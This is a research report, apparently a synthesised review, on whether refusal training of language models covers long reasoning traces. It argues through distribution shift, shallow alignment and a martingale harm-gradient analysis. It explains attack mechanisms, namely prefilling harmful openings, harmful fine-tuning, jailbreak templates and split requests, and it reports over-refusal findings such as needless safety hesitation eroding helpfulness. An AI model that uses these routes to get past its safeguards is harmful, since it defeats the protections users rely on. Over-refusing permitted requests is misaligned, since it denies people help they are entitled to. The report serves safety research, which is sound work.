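# Does safety fine-tuning cover long reasoning? Refusal training as a distribution shift problem

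## What does it mean to call this a distribution shift?

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of a language model's training, after it has learned to predict text, that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In the classic form, a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses in the next few words. Reasoning models first write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, so by the time they begin the answer they are continuing a text that may be unlike anything in the safety examples. Machine learning researchers call a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on a distribution shift. There is a good deal of theory about distribution shift, but applying it requires specifying which distributions differ and in what respect.

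### States, policies and traces

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. *From r to Q* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) both treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token $y_t$, which is added to the current state to form the next one. The policy, $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, is the rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states in one response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, quote a refusal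 by the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat to explain how to break into a house. The refusal is 325 tokens long, so as training data it would provide 325 training examples, each with a state one token longer than the last.

Developers usually combine several methods of safety fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses written by people or another model. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to such preferences, then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Supervised fine-tuning on responses written by others is off-policy, because the model learns at states reached by text it did not write. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, because the current model writes the text it learns from. *Latent Personality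 Alignment* (2026) notes that the results of supervised fine-tuning depend on what the dataset covers.

A reasoning model produces a block of text, the reasoning trace, between the prompt and the final answer. Its length varies widely. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) gives median lengths of 5,700 to 25,400 tokens for six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), but only 1,700 and 1,100 for traces from two closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 4.8. In *TRACE* (2026), the means range from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 in one experiment and 3,903 in another. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out, the decision to refuse could fall anywhere in the trace, whereas in an ordinary chat model it falls at one narrow point.

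### Covariate shift

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the most studied kind of distribution shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. Statisticians call this covariate shift because the inputs, or covariates, change while the rule for labeling them stays the same. *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with introducing it.

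For refusal training, put states in the place of pictures. Write $p_S(s)$ for the probability of meeting state $s$ in safety fine-tuning (S for source), $p_T(s)$ for its probability in use (T for target), and $\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)$ for the desired response to that state. Covariate shift then means

$$p_S(s) \neq p_T(s), \qquad \pi^*_S(\cdot \mid s) = \pi^*_T(\cdot \mid s).$$

Training reduces the average loss over the source states, $R_S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_S}[\ell(\pi, s)]$, where $\ell$ measures how far the model's response at $s$ falls short of the desired one. Users encounter $R_T(\pi)$, the same average taken over $p_T$. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that minimises $R_S$ can do much worse on $R_T$, because nothing in its training optimised for the target.

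The textbook definition does not fit perfectly. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) includes a condition that shorter definitions leave out: every input with nonzero probability in use must also have nonzero probability in training. When demonstrations stop after a few hundred tokens, a state 10,000 tokens deep has zero probability in training, so the strict definition does not hold.

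Developers also probably don't have a settled $\pi^*$ for the middle of a trace. For example, they may not have decided whether the model may think through a dangerous procedure in order to judge it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) surveys the safety data that researchers have built for reasoning models. The recipes teach different things, and each amounts to a different $p_S$. DirectRefusal supplies short templated refusals, while SafeChain supplies long off-policy traces from a stronger model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own traces under an added instruction to refuse, which is much closer to on-policy.

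The largest difference from the cats and dogs example is that a language model's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so $p_T$ depends partly on the model itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a familiar worry from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert: small early deviations carry the learner into states where it copies the expert less well, which leads to further deviations.

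*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "distribution shift" to mean how far safety data pull a model away from its earlier way of reasoning, which reduces its reasoning accuracy. That meaning compares one model before and after fine-tuning. In this report, the phrase refers to the shift between training and use.

### How to measure refusal and change

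Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given test. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, insist on reporting the two together. Both are needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so 5.33% got a harmful answer. Over-refusal was 0%. With the claude.ai system prompt, the attack success rate was 0.47% and over-refusal was 0.34%. The grading was strict, and some of the 5.33% were responses that refused the explicit request but then gave related detail.

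KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

in units called nats, and it is zero only when the two agree. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions in a standard test set. Suppose that the base model, the same model before safety training, would do so 5% of the time. Sorting openings into just two kinds, refusal and anything else, the divergence is $0.961 \ln(0.961/0.05) + 0.039 \ln(0.039/0.95) \approx 2.72$ nats. Now suppose that deep in a harmful text the trained model turns to a refusal with probability 6% and the base model with 5%. The divergence is about 0.001 nats, and at that point safety training has changed next to nothing.

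*SAVeR²* (2026) averages this quantity over a dataset separately for each token position $k$:

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

A curve that starts high and soon drops indicates shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens.

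### What a good test score leaves open

Suppose a developer's safety examples contain many states that call for a refusal. Of these, 99% lie within 200 tokens of the end of the prompt, and none lies beyond 400. The developer tests the finished model on fresh cases from the same distribution, and it fails on 0.5% of them. In deployment, the model runs with reasoning switched on and generates 10,000 tokens before it decides how to respond.

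The score is weak evidence even about the far end of the training distribution. A model that never failed within 200 tokens and failed half the time beyond them would have an overall failure rate of $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.5\%$, exactly what the developer saw. At 10,000 tokens the score constrains nothing. Let $q$ be the share of harmful requests in use that the model settles at such deep states, let $r$ be its failure rate there, and let the rest go as they did in the test. The failure rate in use is then

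$$(1-q) \times 0.005 + q\,r.$$

If $q$ is 0.3, this can be anywhere from 0.35% to 30.35%, depending on $r$. If every request is settled deep in a trace, as in the invented case, it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) turns this into a puzzle modelled on "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a condition E holds throughout training and stops holding in use, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe when E holds or dangerous when E does not. Training that rewards safe responses rewards saferous ones equally. For long reasoning, E could be "fewer than 400 tokens so far", and the two rules would then fit any number of short examples equally well. If the model still learns to be safe rather than saferous, it does so because of a bias in how it generalises, and the strength of that bias has to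 be measured by experiment.

The obvious experiment is to test the model as people use it. Anthropic partly did this, because Fable 5.1 runs only with its reasoning on, so the 94.67% figure reflects whatever traces the model wrote. It measures $p_T$ for single requests, but not for requests that arrive late in a long conversation.

### Length, reasoning and harmful content

A state can be deep because the prompt or earlier conversation is long, or because the model has already reasoned for a long time. Separately, the text so far may already contain harmful material. Tests often change more than one of these at once. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt handled 99.90% of single harmful requests harmlessly, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of longer conversations. This difference can't be attributed to length, because the conversations also had a simulated user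 working towards a harmful goal, and graders judged each one as a whole. Anthropic's reviewers did sometimes see the model relax a limit it had already set, and the company lists holding a safety judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of prompt length more cleanly, by placing plainly worded harmful requests inside long contexts. On average, the 15 models tested responded safely 100% of the time with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. When the researchers split each request into two harmless-looking fragments that the model had to put together, the average was 60% even with no added context. Having to infer the aim lowered the average far more than 64,000 tokens of extra text did, although Gemini-3-flash fell to 55% on plain requests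 at full length.

In the same study, more reasoning effort by the model had the opposite effect and improved refusal. Results from padded prompts therefore cannot substitute for results from long reasoning traces, even when the token counts match.

Harmful content can matter even when it is only a few tokens long. When Qi and colleagues began the model's response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text that models write themselves. On 1,000 harmful prompts, most frontier models rarely reasoned harmfully, but when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. This is a correlation, and the prompts that draw out harmful reasoning may simply be the harder ones. To isolate the effect of harmful content,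 an experimenter would have to compare harmful and harmless text of equal length placed before the same request.

### Two predictions

Let $g(t)$ be the probability that the model gives the desired response to a harmful request once it is $t$ tokens past the prompt. One prediction is that $g(t)$ stays close to $g(0)$ because the model has learned something general about harmful requests that does not depend on position. The alternative is that $g(t)$ falls as the states become less like those in training.

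Some evidence that refusal training carries over to longer responses comes from models' internal activity. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn at various depths of a response and examined the model's internal activity at those tokens. Harmful and harmless texts became easier to tell apart as depth increased. But a model can recognise harm without refusing, and the signal was much weaker at the tokens the model had written itself. There is also some theoretical support. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations a learner needs can be independent of the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies is not too complex. However, their proof assumes full-length demonstrations, so it does not cover a model that was trained on 200-token responses and then generates 10,000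 tokens.

The case for fading goes back at least to *Jailbroken* (2023), which observed that pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model can be competent in areas where it was never taught to refuse. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety itself is partly responsible for the failure. In simulated drone flight and office software, agents copied a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on their training tasks, but copying the safe teacher generalised considerably worse to new tasks. This supports the prediction only by analogy, because new tasks are not deeper states. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) gives more direct evidence by tracking an internal refusal signal along whole reasoning traces. In poorly aligned models, the signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, instead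 of declining gradually as one might have expected. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

A steady $g(t)$ would not show that safety training covers long reasoning, because a model could keep it steady by becoming more reluctant to help with any request as it reasons. *AdvChain* (2025) took harmless prompts that models ended up refusing and scored each reasoning step for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Scores began above 4.5 but fell after one needless hesitation about safety, often to below 2 in the second half of the reasoning.

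## Does safety training cover only short texts and first tokens?

How far refusal must generalise depends on which states the safety examples contained. Academic researchers release many of the datasets they use to train open-weight reasoning models, so this is partly public for those models. The safety examples are mostly short, typically a few hundred tokens. Training on short examples could still change a model's behaviour throughout a response. The evidence that it mainly changes the first few tokens comes from older chat models.

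### How long are the examples?

DirectRefusal is an extreme case. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,000 harmful questions in BeaverTails, an older safety dataset. Every example has the reasoning trace "I should not answer this question!" followed by an ordinary refusal of a few sentences. The dataset contains no example in which the model reasons about a harmful request for longer than one sentence.

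SafeChain has longer traces. To build it, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*SAFECHAIN*, 2025) started from 50,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model respond to each prompt five times, and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier judged all five responses safe. This left 40,000 examples, 17,888 with harmful prompts and 22,112 with harmless ones. One example, which Huang and colleagues reprint, is a request for classified FBI information. Its trace runs to about 280 words, but the sentence that rules out helping comes within the first 70. The rest covers the reasons for refusing and how to word the refusal.

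In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each, using a prompt that included the relevant safety policy. GPT-4o then scored the results, and only 2,368 got full marks. The researchers cut these to 1,000 while balancing topics and sources. An extended version, *STAR-1* (2025), prints a sample trace of about 150 words and reports that a limit of 8,192 tokens was long enough for every example.

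Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, give average lengths for six kinds of safety data. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates (ready-made disguises meant to get past a model's refusals), collected responses of each kind, and sampled 1,000 that a classifier judged safe. The longest kind, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote without special instructions, averaged 566 tokens, and nine in ten were no longer than 837. The shortest kind that still contained reasoning averaged 155. (The paper doesn't name the unit, but tokens fit, because a fixed refusal of eight words plus the two markers around an empty trace counts as 17.)

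The safety filter shortened the longest kind of data, which had averaged 774 tokens, and lowered its 90th percentile from 1,354 tokens to 837. The other kinds hardly changed in length. SafeChain's stricter rule probably had a similar effect, since Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones. Such a filter can discard some of the deep states that a developer would most want to cover. It also discards the prompts on which the teacher model sometimes failed. According to *Safety for Whom?*, another dataset, UnsafeChain, instead includes hard prompts that at first produced unsafe outputs and pairs them with corrected responses.

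Reasoning in use can be much longer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, averages 7,554 tokens on graduate-level science questions and 14,895 on competition mathematics. The mathematics average is 26 times the average length of the longest safety data from Zhang and colleagues. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch for plainly harmful requests, which need less reasoning than a mathematics problem. It is more relevant to long technical tasks whose harmful purpose becomes clear only partway through.

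The harmless examples in the same training mix averaged 1,428 tokens, so long reasoning usually preceded a helpful answer and short reasoning a refusal. A model could learn to use length as a cue for whether to refuse, although nobody intended that.

These datasets are all academic, and it is unclear how well they represent what leading laboratories use. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason through written safety policies, relies on proprietary data. Outsiders can't measure the length of those examples, which may be much longer than the academic ones.

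### Does longer safety reasoning help?

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on each kind of safety data plus 100 harmless examples. They then asked each model 50 harmful questions in three forms: as written, reworded to be persuasive, and refined over several attempts by an attacking model. The rates below are averages over the four models, and the attack success rates are also averages over the three forms.

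| Safety examples | Mean length (tokens) | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further safety training | – | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special instructions | 566 | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to look out for risks | 435 | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, also told to refuse at once and consistently | 397 | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Fixed checklist of harm categories | 176 | 4.2% | 9.4% |
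| Short free-form reasoning | 155 | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Empty trace and fixed refusal | 17 | 31.5% | 4.8% |

The longest examples did worse than every other kind that contained reasoning, though their length was probably not the reason. Two-thirds of them had a flaw the researchers call weak vacillation, which means rejecting the core request but considering complying with its harmless details, such as a persona the user asked for. On the 7-billion-parameter model, removing examples with any of the other flaws the researchers had identified made no difference, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Once the content was sound, examples of 155 tokens worked about as well as examples of 397.

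Removing the reasoning usually hurt. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the empty traces left the attack success rate unchanged at 63.3%. On Qwen3-14B they cut it from 60% to 1.3%, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. In the extended version of *STAR-1*, deleting the traces from the training data lowered the safety of three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 percentage points, with a loss of 36.2 points for the smallest model and 5.1 for the largest. Ordinary chat models, however, gained more from the data without traces. Some reasoning models did too. In *ThinkSafe*, the very small Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly fewer harmful responses when its training refusals had no reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the 40,000 SafeChain prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, which doesn't write traces. Its rate of safe responses on one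 test rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, compared with 53.4% after training with the SafeChain traces. Its score on one of three programming tests fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, but rose on the other two.

These results concern how much reasoning a safety example needs, which is a separate question from whether the model stays safe after long reasoning. A model that has learned to refuse quickly will respond to a harmful request with a short trace, so the test seldom reaches states deep in its reasoning. In a mild example from Huang and colleagues, a reasoning model asked for "the f word" in Spanish deliberated for over 700 words and then supplied it. After training on DirectRefusal, the same model wrote its one memorised sentence and declined. In the notation of the previous section, the training changed $p_T$, the distribution of states in use, by keeping the model out of deep states. It did not necessarily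 improve the model's behaviour in the ones it still reaches.

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on safety examples with empty reasoning traces refused without reasoning when they recognised a request as harmful. When they missed the harm, the models sometimes reasoned at length and gave a harmful answer, and their safety examples had included no reasoning of this kind.

A quick refusal also depends on the harm being easy to spot. *RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they resisted attacks than when the attacks succeeded. It concludes that more complex prompts call for more safety reasoning. The finding is a correlation, and a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write about safety. Even so, Zhang and colleagues' 50 questions can't rule out that harder cases need longer reasoning. They also trained only by supervised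 fine-tuning.

The success of the shortest data should also be discounted somewhat. DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 60.4% to 0.8%, while 1,000 SafeChain examples cut it only to 30.8%. But the test questions and DirectRefusal's questions both came from BeaverTails, while SafeChain's prompts came from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so a model that had started refusing harmless questions would have looked equally safe. DirectRefusal lowered the model's average reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered it to 56.3%.

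Safety data can also shorten reasoning on unrelated problems. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Qwen3-8B's average length on science questions fell from 7,554 tokens to 3,449 after training on STAR-1 and to 5,105 after training on SafeChain. On competition mathematics, it still averaged over 12,000 tokens after training on either dataset. So a thousand safety examples of modest length don't stop a model from reasoning at length when the problem is hard enough.

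### The case that alignment is shallow

Some methods for reasoning models deliberately target the first tokens. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), SafePath fine-tunes a model to begin its trace with a fixed safety statement. Two years earlier, Qi and colleagues argued that ordinary safety training also acts largely on the first tokens, though unintentionally, and coined the term "shallow safety alignment" for this.

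Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with a stock refusal phrase in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. On the same instructions, Google's chat model Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Such uniform openings raise the possibility that the models' safety depends mostly on how their responses begin.

To test this, the researchers inserted a refusal opening for the base models to continue. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions with no inserted opening, 14.4% after "I apologize", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once started, usually continues. So a developer could make a base model look safe just by making it likely to start with a few particular words.

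That result shows a shortcut is available. To test whether safety training had produced this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions, then measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in these answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means that once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

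The models' behaviour was consistent with this. Starting their responses with the first few tokens of these same harmful answers raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%. This attack is practical because anyone running an open-weight model can write the start of its response, and some commercial services have offered the same feature.

Fine-tuning exposed the same weakness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens, which is consistent with refusals having depended on those tokens. As a remedy, the researchers proposed recovery examples, which start with harmful text and then turn to a refusal.

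### From chat models to reasoning models

The experimental evidence is good for the models tested, but those models date from 2023 and 2024 and do not write reasoning traces. The measurements by position covered only tens of tokens, so they do not show how a model behaves 5,000 tokens in. They also used harmful text from another model, whereas a reasoning model more often gets that far through its own text, much of it harmless.

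The KL curve has a further complication. For two models $P$ and $Q$, the divergence over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that $P$ writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,Q(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y_{<k} \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the first few tokens contribute 2.7 nats to the KL divergence between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model, and every later token contributes 0.01. The next 30 tokens then add only 0.3 nats, and the alignment looks shallow. Over 10,000 tokens, however, the later tokens add 100 nats, which is most of the difference between the models. That difference may not be related to safety, because KL divergence counts everything that chat training changed, including tone and format.

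A refusal opening also does not guarantee a safe answer from a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues report a failure in which the trace concludes that the model should refuse to plan a theft, and the answer begins "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The answer then gives a step-by-step guide to committing fraud. This is a single case, and the attack that produced it is much stronger than a plain request.

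### The training method matters too

Qi and colleagues studied finished chat models, so their results may depend on how the developers trained them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters themselves. They trained separate copies of each model with plain supervised fine-tuning, with supervised fine-tuning on examples that also explain why a request is safe or harmful, and with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. The supervised data consisted of 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for both, as *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes.

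The table first gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that the researchers posed both plainly and in various disguises. It then gives over-refusal on harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Plain supervised | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
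| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to supervised training improved both numbers for all three models. The advantage was much smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of harder disguised requests. There, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 44.2% to 38.6% for Gemma and made no real difference for Qwen. ORPO had the lowest attack success rates on this set, 3.4% for Gemma and 18.8% for Qwen.

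Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how each model computes a refusal. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer's internal activity is a long list of numbers. They subtracted the average activity on 256 harmless prompts from the average on 256 harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". In all three models, plain supervised training and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers under plain supervised training and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network under training with reasoning.

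Depth here means depth in the network. The researchers did not measure how refusal changes with token position, so a model whose refusal is spread over many layers could still have shallow alignment in Qi and colleagues' sense. Still, the comparison suggests that a curve measured on one chat model may not hold for a reasoning model trained differently.

The comparison between methods is less controlled than intended. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it a different set of 11,179 prompts. Training with reasoning necessarily adds text that the plain version lacks. The Llama model trained with ORPO scored only 28.5% on a sample of multiple-choice questions where guessing gives about 25%, so its low attack success rate could partly come from a general lack of competence.

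Some of the internal differences coincided with differences in vulnerability. After plain supervised training, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role play and similar changes of framing, and the other two methods reduced this weakness. Qwen resisted such framing better but remained vulnerable to requests written in simple codes. The researchers attribute the contrast to differences in which components produce refusals. Attention heads, which pass information between tokens, mattered most in the plainly trained Llama, while in Qwen most of the effect came from the blocks that process each token separately. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only three models that differ in many ways.

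## Why does training change the early tokens most?

Fine-tuning on a refusal gives every token equal weight in the loss, yet Qi and colleagues found that chat models differ from their base models mainly in the opening tokens. Researchers have attributed this to which partial responses appear in training, to the way a response's harm depends on its opening, and to what base models can already write. It matters for reasoning models which explanation is right, because some imply that the effect stays near the start of any text, while others allow it to shift thousands of tokens into a trace.

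### States that training rarely visits

Qi and colleagues attribute the larger change in early tokens to the training data. Supervised examples imitate human writing, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so the examples contain no cases where a harmful answer is already under way. On-policy reinforcement learning could supply such cases. But once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has few chances to penalise what it would write next.

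If a model begins a harmful answer to one in every 10,000 harmful requests, a training run that samples 100,000 responses to such requests will include about ten that begin this way. An attacker who writes the beginning of the response himself can make every response begin this way.

This explanation fits preference optimisation less well. Each training pair includes a complete harmful response, so training does cover late harmful states, as text to make less likely. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of the method, to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the safety training. They then compared the probability of each token in 200 harmful responses before and after DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the log-probability fell by 3.3 nats on average,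 which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. A version of DPO that went from easy pairs to hard ones lowered it by 9.0 nats.

A model that becomes less likely to produce one harmful wording may still produce another instead of refusing. But the models did become safer. When Kumar and colleagues forced responses to begin with harmful text, the attack success rate was 82–89% before training, 34–60% after standard DPO and 15–29% after the easy-to-hard version. So training can change late tokens considerably when its data include them.

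### How much each token decides

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. It concerns training that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the complete response, and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its base model.

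Fix a prompt, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens, with the model writing the rest:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t].$$

Before the model writes anything, $h_0$ is its average harm on that prompt, and at the last token, $h_T$ is the actual score. Each token can move $h_t$ up or down, but the average of its next value over the possible next tokens always equals its current value. This makes $h_t$ a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

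Token $t$ brings a change of $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the expected square of this change, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information summed over all positions equals the variance of the harm score.

The next step is to find how each position contributes to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. A standard identity from reinforcement learning gives

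$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The expression after the summation sign is the score function, the change in the weights that would make token $y_t$ more likely. Its average over all possible tokens at that position is zero, because their probabilities must still add up to one. Now replace $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ with $h_0$ plus the sum of all the changes, and look at position $t$. The changes before $t$ have already happened, so they only multiply something that averages zero. The changes after $t$ average zero whichever token the model chose at $t$. Only $\Delta_t$ is left, and the gradient becomes

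$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

with the covariance taken over the choice of $y_t$. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens always determine the harm score of the whole response. After the horizon, $h_t$ stays constant, so harm information and gradient are both zero. Only the KL penalty then affects those tokens, and it pulls them towards the base model. Before the horizon, the size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot make alignment deep, however well they are optimised, and proposes adding a penalty that would create a gradient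 at every position.

### A three-token example

In a simple example, a response has three tokens. The model uses the first to refuse (probability 60%) or comply (40%). If it complies, the second token gives a dangerous detail (75%) or is vague (25%). The third is a full stop or an exclamation mark, with equal probability. Harm is 1 if the response contains the dangerous detail and 0 otherwise.

At the start, the expected harm is $h_0 = 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$. A refusal changes it to 0, and compliance changes it to 0.75. Their probability-weighted average is still 0.3, as the martingale property requires. The harm information of the first token is therefore $0.6 \times 0.3^2 + 0.4 \times 0.45^2 = 0.135$. The second token changes $h$ only after compliance, from 0.75 to either 1 or 0, so its harm information is $0.4 \times (0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75^2) = 0.075$. The third token never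 changes $h$, so the harm horizon is 2. The total harm information, 0.21, equals the variance of a score that is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise.

To compute the gradient, suppose each choice has one adjustable parameter, its log-odds. The score function for the first token is then $+0.6$ if the model complies and $-0.4$ if it refuses. Its covariance with $h_1$ is $0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0 \times (-0.4) = 0.18$. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

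| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Refuse or comply | Vague or dangerous | Full stop or exclamation mark |
| Harm information | 0.135 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Gradient when compliance falls to 1% | 0.0074 | 0.0019 | 0 |

The last row shows the case where training has cut compliance from 40% to 1% and left the second choice unchanged. Average harm is 0.75%, so the model looks safe, and the gradient at the second token has fallen to a fortieth of its earlier size. But anyone who forces the first token to be compliant still gets the dangerous detail 75% of the time.

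The second token lies inside the harm horizon, so the zero-gradient theorem does not apply to it. Its gradient is weak because the model seldom reaches it, which is the data explanation again. Young uses the horizon to explain why attacks that supply a harmful opening succeed. But if the opening is only a few words, and a refusal after them would still leave the whole response harmless, the horizon has not yet passed. In that case, the rarity of such openings in training explains the attack's success better than the theorem does.

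### What the base model can already write

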